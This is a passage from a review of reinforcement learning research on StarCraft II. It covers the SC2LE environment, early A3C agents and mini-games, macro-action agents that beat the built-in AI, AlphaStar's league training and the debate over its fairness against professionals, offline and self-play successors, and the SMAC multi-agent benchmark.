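The total therefore depends heavily on the screen resolution. With 64 by 64 pixels, the same command has about 34 million variants. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) gives about 10²⁶ choices per step for the same game, presumably because it defines a single action differently. Neither number measures how many sensible moves a player has.

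A StarCraft II player decides early which units to build, and may not learn whether this was a good choice until the armies meet, thousands of steps later.

### What the agent sees and does

SC2LE has two main layers of software. Blizzard's StarCraft II API lets a program start games, receive observations and issue commands. DeepMind's PySC2, an open-source Python package, adapts the API for reinforcement learning.

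PySC2 gives the agent *feature layers* instead of the game's ordinary picture. Each layer is a simplified map of one property, such as unit type, owner, health, or current visibility. One set of layers covers what the camera shows, and a coarser set, the minimap, covers the whole map. The agent also receives numbers that a human player can read on the screen, such as the stock of minerals.

The feature layers show the ground from directly above, so a unit has the same size wherever it stands. The real game's angled camera shows a person slightly more of the back of the scene and slightly less of the front. To check that the layers did not severely handicap agents, Vinyals and colleagues played the game with them and found that 64 by 64 pixels were enough to select and control even small units.

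The actions resemble the controls of a human player. To move a unit across the screen, a person presses the M key, may hold down Shift to queue the order behind earlier ones, and clicks on the destination. PySC2 combines these inputs into one function:

move_screen(queued, (x, y))

The agent chooses one of about 300 functions and fills in its arguments, which come in 13 types. It has to select a unit before moving it, so even a simple order takes at least two decisions.

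Many functions are unavailable at any given moment. For example, a player cannot move units without selecting some. PySC2 sends a list of the available functions with each observation, and the agents use *action masking*, which sets the probability of every unavailable function to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. Human players get the same information from the buttons on their screen.

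In the experiments, the agents made one decision every eight game steps, or about 180 *actions per minute* (APM). Human players typically manage 30 to 300 APM, and professionals often exceed 500 in bursts. When DeepMind (2016) announced the StarCraft project, it promised to keep agents within human limits because very fast control does not necessarily demonstrate intelligence. However, the game in SC2LE pauses while the agent computes, so agents do not face the time pressure that people do.

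SC2LE also includes a *raw interface*, which lists all visible units with their exact positions and properties. The fog of war remains, but there is no camera, so the agent sees at once everything its units can see. The agent can also give orders to any unit without selecting it first. Vinyals and colleagues called this "cheating" in comparisons between agents and people, since no human player has such information or precision. They did not train their own agents with it, but provided it for other uses, such as scripted bots.

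### Two rewards

SC2LE offers two rewards for the full game. The *win/loss reward* is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, given only when the match ends. It measures what researchers care about, but if an untrained agent always loses, the reward doesn't show which of its thousands of decisions were better.

Players see the *Blizzard score* after a match, and SC2LE makes it available throughout. It adds up the player's current resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Collecting minerals raises it and losing units lowers it. Spending minerals on a new building leaves it unchanged, because the building's value replaces that of the minerals. The agent can therefore receive a reward every few seconds, but the score does not depend directly on defeating the opponent.

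### The first full-game experiments

Vinyals and colleagues trained their agents with *Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic* (A3C). In this method, the network produces both a policy and a value v(s), which estimates the return from situation s. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares the return G with the estimate:

advantage = G − v(s)

Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it worked out better than expected, and less likely if its advantage is negative. In these experiments, G included the rewards from up to 40 decisions plus the network's estimate of what would follow. A further term discourages the policy from settling on a few actions too early. "Asynchronous" means many copies of the agent, here 64, play at the same time and update one shared network.

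A policy that gave each complete action its own probability would need millions of outputs. The agents instead chose the function and each of its arguments independently:

π(action | s) = π(function | s) × π(argument 1 | s) × π(argument 2 | s) × …

This makes the policy manageable, but the agent chooses where to click without taking into account what the click is for.

The researchers compared three networks. Atari-net, adapted from earlier work on Atari, compresses the layers into a list of numbers before choosing an action. FullyConv keeps the map's spatial layout throughout, which should help it choose where to click. FullyConv LSTM adds a memory. The researchers trained each network 100 times with random hyperparameters, for 600 million decision steps per run. Each run covered 4.8 billion game steps, or almost seven years of play at 22.4 steps a second, compared with about 38 days in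 the usual Atari budget.

"StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning" tested agents on the full game using Abyssal Reef, a map from professional competition. Both sides played Terran, the opponent was the easiest built-in AI, and a match still undecided after 30 minutes counted as a tie. No agent learned to win a single game.

No agent trained on the win/loss reward developed a workable strategy. The most successful one, a FullyConv agent without memory, used the Terrans' ability to lift some buildings off the ground to move them out of reach. The easy AI then struggled to destroy them all within 30 minutes. This let the agent score 0 for a draw instead of −1 for a loss, but brought it no closer to winning.

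Most agents trained on the Blizzard score kept their initial workers mining and built nothing. This was probably because disturbing the workers reduces income immediately, while a new worker or building helps only later. Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, later observed that an agent trying to raise its Blizzard score could miss the best moment to attack the enemy base, so a higher score did not always mean more wins.

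### The mini-games

Vinyals and colleagues thought of the seven mini-games as unit tests, which an agent should pass fairly easily if it is to have a chance at the full game. Three of them show the range of difficulty:

- In CollectMineralShards, the agent controls two marines and earns points for picking up minerals scattered over the map. The best approach is to send the marines in different directions.
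- In DefeatRoaches, nine marines face four roaches, a Zerg unit. The agent earns 10 points for each roach it kills and loses one for each marine that dies. Whenever it defeats all four roaches, four more appear and it receives five more marines.
- In BuildMarines, the agent has to produce workers, collect minerals, construct two kinds of building in the right order and then train marines. The map allows only the actions needed for this.

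The table gives average scores. The tester is a DeepMind employee at novice level, and the Grandmaster is a player at professional level.

| Player | CollectMineralShards | DefeatRoaches | BuildMarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 17 | 1 | below 1 |
| Random search | 32 | 51 | 8 |
| Tester | 133 | 41 | 138 |
| Grandmaster | 177 | 215 | 133 |
| Atari-net | 96 | 101 | below 1 |
| FullyConv | 103 | 100 | 3 |
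| FullyConv LSTM | 104 | 98 | 6 |

In DefeatRoaches, the agents scored more than twice as much as the tester but less than half as much as the Grandmaster, so whether they reached human level depends on which player they are compared with. In BuildMarines, all three failed almost completely after hundreds of millions of training steps, and random search beat them. Random search generates many untrained networks, plays 20 episodes with each and keeps the one with the highest average score.

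The agents' scores are also biased upward, because each comes from the best of 100 runs. In DefeatRoaches, one agent scored 373 in its best episode, compared with 363 for the Grandmaster, but the agent's average was much lower.

Others had trouble matching even these results with fewer resources. Alghanem and P G (2018), in *Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic Agent for Starcraft II*, ran A3C with 4 to 16 parallel agents for a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. Their highest score in DefeatRoaches was 54. In BuildMarines, the agent had not built any marines after 4,000 episodes, when they ran out of storage. They had more success with *transfer learning*, in which a network trained on one task is the starting point for learning another. A network that had first learned DefeatRoaches learned CollectMineralShards faster than one that started from scratch. Both tasks involve selecting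 units and moving them around the screen.

DeepMind's results improved quickly. Zambaldi and colleagues built an agent with a *relational module*, which compares every location in its internal map of the scene with every other location. It scored 196 in CollectMineralShards, 303 in DefeatRoaches and 123 in BuildMarines. Its average score was higher than the Grandmaster's in four of the seven mini-games, though two of those leads were very small (62 to 61 and 736 to 727).

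A control agent without the relational module scored 187, 295 and 120 in the same three games, so most of the improvement over 2017 came from other changes. Zambaldi and colleagues list a better learning algorithm, better tuning, a different way of selecting actions and longer training. They trained for 10 billion steps, almost 17 times as many as in 2017.

### Learning from human matches

Vinyals and colleagues also trained networks to imitate people, using 800,000 recorded matches from Blizzard's online rankings. The players ranged from casual to professional, although fewer than 1% of the recordings came from top players. The players averaged 153 actions per minute, and 43% of their actions only moved the camera.

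At each moment, the network had to predict the player's next action and the eventual winner. It chose the right function about 38% of the time, compared with 4% for an untrained network, but predicted the exact point of a click on the main screen only about 10% of the time. Its click predictions were slightly more accurate when it could take the chosen function into account, which the A3C agents could not do because they chose the function and the point independently. Its predictions of the winner were no better than chance in the first two minutes and reached 65% accuracy after 15 minutes. Even professional commentators, who can see the whole map, often predict the wrong winner.

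When the imitating network played the full game, it built army units. It also outperformed all the A3C agents on BuildMarines, even though it had the full set of actions to choose from. The researchers concluded that imitation was a promising starting point for reinforcement learning, and DeepMind later took this approach with AlphaStar.

### Beating the built-in AI

In September 2018, two Chinese groups reported agents that beat much stronger levels of the built-in AI in the full game. Both did so by giving the agent fewer, more meaningful choices.

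*TStarBots* (Sun et al., 2018), from Tencent, defines 165 *macro-actions* for the Zerg, each of which carries out a complete task. The macro-action for building a roach warren, which makes roaches available, chooses a worker and a valid location at random and gives the order, so the agent only has to decide when to build it. The macro-actions also include the rules for which buildings and units require which others. A person can read these rules in a tutorial, but an agent would otherwise have to discover them by trial and error.

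To speed up training, the learning agent TStarBot1 used only three of 100 possible combat macro-actions, each an order to attack one zone of the map from another. It made a decision about every two seconds, which shortened a match to between 300 and 1,200 decisions. The win/loss reward was now enough for the agent to learn from, although the A3C agents had learned almost nothing from it. After one to two days of training on one GPU and 3,840 CPUs, the better of two versions won 99% of its games against level 6 of the game's built-in AI and 81% against level 10, the strongest.

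One control experiment shows how much the macro-actions contributed. An agent that picked them at random had a win rate of 13.3% against the easiest AI, counting ties as half a win. The A3C agents had never beaten that opponent on the same map, although they played Terran instead of Zerg. The interface also affects the comparison, since TStarBot1 controlled units individually through the raw interface that Vinyals and colleagues had ruled out for comparisons with people. Its macro-actions amounted to 400 to 800 APM, well above the human average.

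An agent could beat the built-in AI without learning. Sun and colleagues' second agent, TStarBot2, consisted entirely of hand-written rules and won 90% of its games against level 10. In informal tests, TStarBot1 always beat TStarBot2 by attacking early with large numbers of cheap units. This strategy failed against people once they recognised it. Against players in the Platinum and Diamond leagues, which are below the top ranks, TStarBot1 won two of eleven games and TStarBot2 won two of nine.

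Pang and colleagues at Nanjing University derived their macro-actions from recordings of expert players. A program searched the recordings for sequences of commands that often occurred together, and the researchers removed duplicates and meaningless sequences and turned the rest into code. Their agent had two levels. Every eight seconds, a controller chose between a network for running the base and one for fighting, and the chosen network then selected a macro-action every second. The agent trained first against weak opponents and then against stronger ones.

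This needed only one machine with four graphics processors, but the task was smaller. The map was much simpler than Abyssal Reef, and the agent used only two basic types of soldier and one base. Its best version won 93% of 100 games against level 7, the strongest AI that does not cheat. It won 43% of games against level 10, which it had not trained against. A version whose army attacked a fixed list of positions won 60% against level 10.

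| | A3C agents, 2017 | TStarBot1, 2018 | Nanjing agent, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Abyssal Reef | Abyssal Reef | Small 64-by-64 map |
| Match-up | Terran against Terran | Zerg against Zerg | Protoss against Terran |
| Choices | About 300 functions with arguments | Hand-written macro-actions | Macro-actions from human matches |
| Time between decisions | About a third of a second | About two seconds | One second |
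| Reward | Win/loss or Blizzard score | Win/loss | Hand-designed mixture |
| Best result | No wins against level 1 | 81% against level 10 | 93% against level 7 |

The three agents faced quite different tasks, although all could be described as playing the full game of StarCraft II against the built-in AI. The results show that reducing the number of actions and shortening the sequence of decisions makes the game learnable, but not which of the two 2018 agents learned better.

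### A benchmark between the extremes

*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on StarCraft II still lacks a middle ground, because simple agents already reach the limit of the mini-games while the full game remains impractical for most laboratories. At least in the 2018 results, the claim about the mini-games does not hold for all seven. In CollectMineralsAndGas, where the agent has to expand its base to gather resources faster, Zambaldi and colleagues' better agent scored 5,055, compared with 7,566 for the Grandmaster.

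Two-Bridge is a map divided by a cliff with two crossings. The agent controls five marines and can win either by reaching a marked spot or by defeating a group of three, five or eight enemy marines. It does not have to build anything, and there is no fog of war. Panda and colleagues trained three standard algorithms for 10 million steps on one workstation, with three runs each. When both goals were about equally far away, win rates generally stayed below 60%. In most failures, the agent reached neither goal within five minutes.

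The agents did best when the marked spot was nearby, and rarely won a fight even with five marines against three. Panda and colleagues conclude that superior numbers are not enough for an agent to learn coordinated fighting. The rewards may also have contributed, since reaching the spot earned 25 points and winning the fight only 10, plus smaller rewards for progress. The training budget was only a sixtieth of what Vinyals and colleagues used for one run in 2017.

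### Promised features and upkeep

Vinyals and colleagues described the 2017 release as a simplified first version. Future releases would let agents play from RGB pixels, the coloured picture that people see, and would rank them by their results in multiplayer matches. The team also hoped to add strict time limits.

Blizzard's API supported matches between agents from the start, although PySC2 at first allowed the full game only against the built-in AI. Rankings came largely from volunteers. Blizzard's instructions for developers, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, list two unofficial ladders for bots, SC2AI and AI Arena. Matches between agents are still not a standard feature of research benchmarks. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) introduces a benchmark for language models that play the full game through text. It compares this benchmark with three earlier StarCraft II benchmarks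 and lists none of the three as supporting play between agents.

RGB pixels have not become the usual input. The agents of 2018 used feature layers or information about individual units, as did those that Panda and colleagues trained in 2026.

Researchers also depend on Blizzard for the game itself, which, unlike Doom, is not open source. Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* announced a Linux version that works only with the API and can run in large numbers on rented servers. To download this version, the maps or the recorded matches, users must accept Blizzard's AI and Machine Learning License by typing a password that states their agreement. Blizzard also warned that new collections of recordings might lag behind game updates, because an update can change the recordings' format.

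The software around StarCraft II is maintained unevenly. According to Ecosyste.ms, Blizzard's C++ library for writing bots was last changed in December 2019, while PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, has a version of the communication software numbered 5.0.14, a number taken from a much later version of the game. Panda and colleagues report that StarCraft II runs reliably on Windows and macOS, but that Linux support is less stable and inconsistently maintained. This makes large experiments difficult, because most computing clusters run Linux.

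## AlphaStar and the rules under which it beat human players

AlphaStar is a StarCraft II agent from DeepMind that learned first by imitating people and then by playing against other agents. In December 2018 it won all ten of its test games against two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind announced the results the following month in *AlphaStar* (2019). Later that year, a new version played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, and reached Grandmaster, the highest of the game's seven leagues. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that it ranked above 99.8% of the active players on the European server. The two versions played under different rules, which are the subject of most of the dispute about AlphaStar.

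### Imitating human players

AlphaStar receives a list of units with their properties and an overview map of the whole battlefield. It then picks an action type, the units that should carry it out, a target and when it will next observe the game. It makes these choices one after another, so the target can depend on the action type, which was not possible for DeepMind's 2017 agents. One action can command any group of the agent's units, which raises the number of possible choices per step to about 10²⁶. An LSTM, a network component with a memory, carries information from earlier in the match.

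The imitation stage used 971,000 recorded matches by players in the top 22%. The network learned to predict each player's next action from the situation and a short summary of the player's strategy. This summary, called *z*, contains the first 20 buildings and units in order, plus a record of everything the player had during the game. One network could therefore learn many ways of playing, and the researchers could later steer it towards any of them. Battle.net ranks players by a matchmaking rating (MMR) based on their wins and losses. Further training on 16,000 games won by players with an MMR above 6,200 raised the network's win rate against the "elite" built-in AI from 87% to 96% in games of Protoss against Protoss.

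On Battle.net, this imitating network had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players, before it had done any reinforcement learning.

### League training

In the next stage, the network played its own games and learned from the win/loss reward. The researchers did not discount this reward, so an early decision counted as much as a late one. The 2017 agents had learned almost nothing from the same reward, but AlphaStar started from a policy that already played sensible games. During training, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning also received the opponent's observations. In one experiment, an agent trained this way won 82% of games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for an agent trained without the extra information. AlphaStar does not need this estimate in real matches, so it plays them without seeing the opponent's observations.

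To keep the agent from forgetting human strategies, the researchers penalised it for moving too far from the network trained to imitate humans, and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy from a human game, summarised as *z*. They measured the effect with Elo ratings, where a larger gap means a more one-sided match. Without any human data, the agent's rating was 149, below the 418 of the easiest built-in AI. Starting from the imitating network raised it to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the strategy summaries raised it to 1,540. These experiments covered one map and one match-up and stopped after 10 billion steps, so they do not rule out that an agent could learn without human data given much more training.

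An agent also needs opponents. In *self-play*, it plays against copies of itself, which are always about as strong as it is. But StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that learns to beat its current self may forget how to beat an earlier version and end up where it started. One remedy, *fictitious self-play*, is to choose opponents at random from all earlier versions. This wastes many games on opponents that the agent almost always beats, so Vinyals and colleagues weighted the choice towards difficult ones:

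probability of playing B = (1 − w_B)ᵖ / sum of (1 − w)ᵖ over all candidates

Here w_B is the agent's win rate against B, and p sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. If p = 2 and the agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three earlier players, it will play about 1% of its next games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third.

The *league* is the growing collection of players from which the agents draw their opponents. At regular intervals, the system saves a copy of an agent, which stays in the league unchanged. Three types of agent train there:

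- *Main agents* try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against the whole league under the rule above, and 15% against former main agents they can no longer beat and earlier exploiters.
- *Main exploiters* play only against the main agents and look for weaknesses in them. Once they beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or run out of time, they join the league and start again from the imitating network.
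- *League exploiters* look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Main exploiters do not target them, so their strategies may have weaknesses of their own.

DeepMind's October 2019 article *AlphaStar* compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, without trying to become all-round players.

In small-scale experiments, adding exploiters improved the main agents. Their Elo rating rose from 1,540 with main agents alone to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 with league exploiters as well. Ordinary self-play scored almost as high as a mixture of self-play and weighted opponents, at 1,519 against 1,540, but its agents forgot more. Their lowest win rate against their own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

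In the full league, 12 agents trained at the same time: a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races. Each agent used 32 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, for 44 days and ran 16,000 matches in parallel. In total, the league used 384 TPUs and produced almost 900 saved players.

### The rules in December 2018 and on the ladder

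| | December 2018 matches | Battle.net test, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | TLO and MaNa, five games each | Players who had agreed to take part, matched by rating |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, as and against |
| Maps | One, Catalyst | Four of the seven in the official pool |
| Camera | None; the agent saw all visible units in full | The agent had to move a camera to see units in full |
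| Action limit | Looser; 277 APM on average | At most 22 actions in any five seconds |
| Delay | 350 milliseconds on average | About 110 milliseconds, plus the agent's own wait between observations, 370 on average |
| Anonymity | Players knew the opponent | Anonymous accounts |
| Game version | 4.6.2 | 4.9.3 |
| Training | 14 days, 16 TPUs per agent | 44 days, 32 TPUs per agent |
| Result | Ten wins in ten games | 61 wins in 90 games |

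Even apart from the interface, the December matches were a narrow test. TLO normally played Zerg, so he was not using his best race. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players and a much harder opponent. DeepMind also drew its players from the strongest mixture of agents in its league and did not use the same one twice, so a professional who found a weakness in one game could not count on finding it in the next.

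The 61 wins in the Battle.net test do not mean that AlphaStar was weaker in 2019. Matchmaking looks for opponents of similar strength, so a player who has reached the right rating should win about half of the games. The rating is a better measure. According to Blizzard's model, a player with rating r beats an opponent with rating s with a probability of about

Φ((r − s) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 568 points gives a win rate of 84%. The researchers calculated the rating that best explained AlphaStar's results, and they checked the method on 200 of TLO's matches. It gave him 6,334 points, and his average on Battle.net was 6,336.

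| Race | Rating after imitation | Rating after 44 days in the league | Wins in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings are at Grandmaster level, but thirty games is a small sample. The Zerg agent's rating was 6,500 against Zerg opponents, based on six games, and 5,531 against Terran, based on ten. In an earlier test, following 27 days of league training, players identified AlphaStar after 50 games, so the researchers stopped the test while its rating was still rising. For the final test, they spread the games over several accounts to keep AlphaStar anonymous.

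### The dispute over speed and precision

The main objection to the December matches was that AlphaStar might have won through better control of its units rather than better strategy. DeepMind's January announcement cited average actions per minute of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. These averages are poor evidence because fights in StarCraft are often decided in a few seconds. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players, and that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure. Human players may also waste actions on redundant or inaccurate clicks, which a program can avoid.

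The other objection was that AlphaStar used the raw interface in the December matches, so it did not have to move a camera to choose where to look, as a person does. DeepMind argued that this made little difference, because a new agent with a camera was almost as strong in internal tests as one without it, with both rated above 7,000 points. MaNa then beat a prototype of the camera agent in a live game, but the prototype had trained for only seven days, so the loss does not show how much the camera mattered. In a later experiment, the imitating network won 96% of its games against the elite built-in AI without the camera and 87% with it.

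The rules for the Battle.net test, which DeepMind developed with Blizzard and professional players, answered much of this criticism. They limited AlphaStar to 22 actions per five seconds, or 264 a minute. According to DeepMind, one of these actions combines a selection, a command and a target, so the game's own counter records it as up to three actions. AlphaStar could therefore reach 792 actions per minute (APM) on that counter. In practice its peaks were lower than those of human players. As Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions a minute, compared with 165 for people, but it exceeded 503 only 0.1% of the time, whereas people exceeded 739 that often.

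Within the league, extra speed did not help. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with different limits on their actions and found that halving the allowed number lowered the Elo rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411. They suspect that the faster agents refined their control of units at the expense of learning varied strategies. This result weakens the claim that AlphaStar depended on speed, but the agents were tested against other agents, whose weaknesses may differ from those of people.

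The revised rules did little to limit AlphaStar's precision. AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, which a person can do only with keys assigned in advance. It could aim at locations outside the camera view more accurately than a person can, although it was less accurate than a person inside the view. It still received the type and exact position of opposing units outside the camera view. It also received facts that people have to remember or work out, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades and the time until a unit could fire again.

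TLO judged that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but not superhuman, and that the matches felt "very fair". He could compare it with the December version, which had beaten him, but he was also a member of the team and a co-author of the *Nature* paper. MaNa, who was not a co-author, called the games compelling and said he could still spot weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of fairness for such matches, and that their test did not measure whether people could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

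### Why the result is hard to repeat or compare

An Atari game from 1980 is the same program today, and any laboratory can run a new agent on it under the old settings. AlphaStar's rating depends on conditions that no longer exist. The rating is relative to about 90,000 players who were active on one server in 2019, and their skills change. Blizzard also replaces the official maps and releases *balance patches*, which make some units stronger or weaker. A few weeks before the test, Blizzard updated the map pool, and DeepMind chose to play only on the four maps that AlphaStar knew instead of retraining it. A new agent with a rating of 6,275 today would not necessarily be as strong as AlphaStar was.

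The two kinds of score also can't be converted into each other, because a human-normalised Atari score compares an agent with one games tester, while AlphaStar's rating placed it above 99.8% of players. An Atari agent usually learns each game from nothing in about 38 days of play, whereas AlphaStar began by learning from nearly a million human games. Even in the shorter training run of 2018, each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. Any comparison of how well the two learn would first have to account for these differences in data.

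Few laboratories could repeat the training. The league needed 384 TPUs for more than six weeks, plus thousands of processor cores per agent to run the game. The *Nature* paper came with pseudocode, the network's settings and the recorded matches, but anyone reproducing the work must still build the training system. The open-source project DI-star did so and reports reaching Grandmaster level. Its project page, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, lists a first set of trained agents that play only Zerg against Zerg.

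### AlphaStar Unplugged

Fixing the data and the opponents is one way to make results comparable. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) does this for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded games. Its dataset contains about 1.4 million matches between players rated above 3,500, or more than 30 years of play. Researchers may run an agent in the game to measure its strength, but may not train on what happens there. One agent has to play all three races on ten maps. The suggested training budget is about 10 billion observations, but the rules do not enforce it.

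The finished agent plays against seven fixed opponents: the strongest built-in AI that does not cheat and six reference agents. The results determine its Elo rating and its *robustness* score. Mathieu and colleagues define robustness as one minus the lowest win rate, but their numbers fit the lowest win rate itself, since the built-in AI has a robustness score of only 3%.

| Agent | Elo | Robustness | Wins against built-in AI |
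|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 1,578 | 50% | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 | 43% | 98% |
| Imitation with fine-tuning | 1,485 | 36% | 95% |
| Imitation | 1,380 | 25% | 88% |
| AlphaStar after imitation, one network for all races | 1,171 | 8% | 75% |
| AlphaStar after imitation, one network per race, fine-tuned | 1,545 | 44% | 94% |
| AlphaStar Final | 2,968 | 100% | 100% |

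The best agent imitates human players, learns to predict the course of a game, and searches through possible continuations before each action. The benchmark's main result is that this agent won 90% of its games against the original AlphaStar agent trained by imitation. That opponent used one network for all races. A stronger version, with a separate network for each race and additional training on top games, has nearly the same Elo rating as the new agents. This version broke the benchmark's rules by specialising, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that much of the 90% win rate was due to a weak opponent. AlphaStar Final, which also learned from playing and used several orders of magnitude more computation, remained far ahead.

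Methods that work on smaller benchmarks often failed. An offline agent based on DQN did not win a single game against the built-in AI. Mathieu and colleagues found that imitation agents without memory beat the built-in AI 84% of the time, while those with an LSTM won 70%. This is surprising in a game with hidden information, but the built-in AI is scripted and may be predictable enough that remembering what a scout saw brings little benefit. With twice the usual training, an agent that used a transformer for memory did better than the one without memory. Because of the cost, the researchers trained only one model for each setting, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

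### Self-play agents of 2026

By 2026, individual developers were training agents for real-time strategy games on much smaller budgets. *Pluto* plays Brood War, the 1998 predecessor of StarCraft II. A single neural network, trained by self-play, controls all three races with no scripted play. *Pluto* connects to the game through BWAPI, a programming interface for bots, so it does not have to read the screen or use a mouse. It makes a decision every sixth frame and runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

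Pluto chooses its opening from a list, based on which openings have won or lost against the current opponent. It can therefore adapt over a series of games, which AlphaStar could not do in its anonymous test. The project page offers the finished program for download but gives no win rates, training time or hardware, so readers cannot yet compare Pluto with AlphaStar.

*Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) reports that a developer using the name ToraxXx trained an agent for Warcraft III, another Blizzard strategy game, on a single desktop computer. The agent receives numbers, such as the positions and health of units, instead of a picture. It won 90% of its games against the "insane" built-in AI, which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate.

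Voss describes the method as self-play, but also writes that the system adjusted the built-in AI's income during training to keep the agent's win rate near 50%. If so, the agent trained on the same scripted opponent it was later tested against, and its 90% win rate does not show how it would do against people or unfamiliar strategies. TStarBot1 also beat a cheating built-in AI, but then lost most of its games against people. The Warcraft agent is more notable for its low cost and lack of hand-written strategy than for its win rate.

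Straka and Schmid's *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent for Generals.io, a grid-based strategy game much simpler than StarCraft II. They trained it without imitation, a league, or extra rewards for intermediate progress, and it still reached first place among more than 5,000 players. According to the project's page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, it won 199 games and lost 70 against the two best humans.

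Not every game with hidden information requires training as elaborate as AlphaStar's. The Generals.io agent could practice for 260 billion steps because its developers had made the simulator 10,000 times faster. StarCraft II researchers cannot rewrite their game in the same way because Blizzard's software is closed.

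## StarCraft unit combat as a team benchmark

AlphaStar commands its whole army with one network, but research on teamwork needs several agents that each see only their own surroundings and have to cooperate. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a benchmark, SMAC, built from StarCraft II. It consists of 14 short battles without mining or building. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the built-in AI, set to level 7, controls the other.

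### How the battles work

The battles range from two units attacking a single defensive structure to 27 marines fighting 30. In some, both armies have the same units, and in others the enemy has more. A few require a particular tactic. On the map corridor, six zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 zerglings cannot surround them. On another map, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which fight at close range and are stronger in a direct fight. The stalkers can win only by *kiting*, which means making the zealots chase them while staying out of reach and killing the zealots one at a time.

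At each step, an agent receives the position, health and type of every unit within a distance of nine, its teammates' last actions, and the shape of the terrain. It cannot tell a teammate outside this range from a dead one. The agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack an enemy within a distance of six. The team shares one reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning. Researchers report the win rate, usually over 32 test battles, and count a battle that runs out of time as a loss.

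SMAC uses SC2LE's raw interface, so its agents do not play as people do. Units in StarCraft II normally shoot back when attacked, but Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the agents' units so that the agents would have to learn when to fight.

### Shared training and separate play

During training, the algorithm may use information about every unit on the map and combine what all the agents observe. During testing, each agent must choose its actions using only its own observations and past actions. Researchers call this *centralised training with decentralised execution*. It suits machines such as robots, which can train together in a simulator but may have to work without a reliable connection.

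The standard algorithm for SMAC is QMIX, which extends DQN to teams. Each agent i has its own network, which estimates a value Qᵢ for each of its actions. During training, a second network combines these values into one estimate for the whole team:

Q_team = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ, state of the battle)

QMIX requires that raising any agent's value, Qᵢ, never lowers the team's value, Q_team. If every agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ, the team's combined action also has the highest Q_team, so the agents do not need to communicate. An older method, VDN, adds up the individual values to get Q_team.

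QMIX's monotonicity constraint prevents it from representing some situations. Suppose two agents earn 12 points if both attack, lose 12 if only one attacks, and get 0 if neither does. Whether one agent should attack then depends on what the other does, and QMIX may wrongly learn that neither should. According to *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021), SMAC mostly avoids this problem because its reward comes largely from damage, which can be divided among the units that caused it.

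In the first experiments, QMIX was the best of the algorithms tested. It won more than 95% of battles on the five easiest maps but made no meaningful progress on three of the five hardest.

### Why SMAC spread

Research on cooperating agents had no standard benchmark when SMAC was released, and many papers used small problems of their own. SMAC's maps ranged from easy to nearly impossible, a range of difficulty that the full game lacks. One training run took 8 to 16 hours on a single graphics card, a tiny fraction of what AlphaStar's league needed. SMAC came with PyMARL, free software that included QMIX and several other algorithms.

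In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperating agents and found that SMAC had soon become one of the two most popular benchmarks in the field. SMAC takes less computation than the full game, but they describe it as one of the most computationally demanding benchmarks for teams of agents. *SMAClite* is a lightweight substitute, created because SMAC requires installing StarCraft II and because changing a battle takes expert knowledge of the game's map editor.

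By 2021, the best published win rates were at or near 100% on most of the 14 most popular maps and between 80% and 90% on the others.

### The open-loop test

These win rates seemed to show that agents had learned to cooperate with limited information. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the agents needed any information about the battle. Each SMAC scenario starts with the same units in the same places and has little randomness, so a team might win by repeating a fixed sequence of actions, as the Brute did on Atari before sticky actions.

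The researchers trained agents with two leading algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO, the second of which learns a policy directly. Normal agents received the usual observations, while open-loop agents received only the current time step and their own identity, so they could not see allies, enemies or their own health. The researchers first trained open-loop agents with MAPPO, then tried QMIX on the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved.

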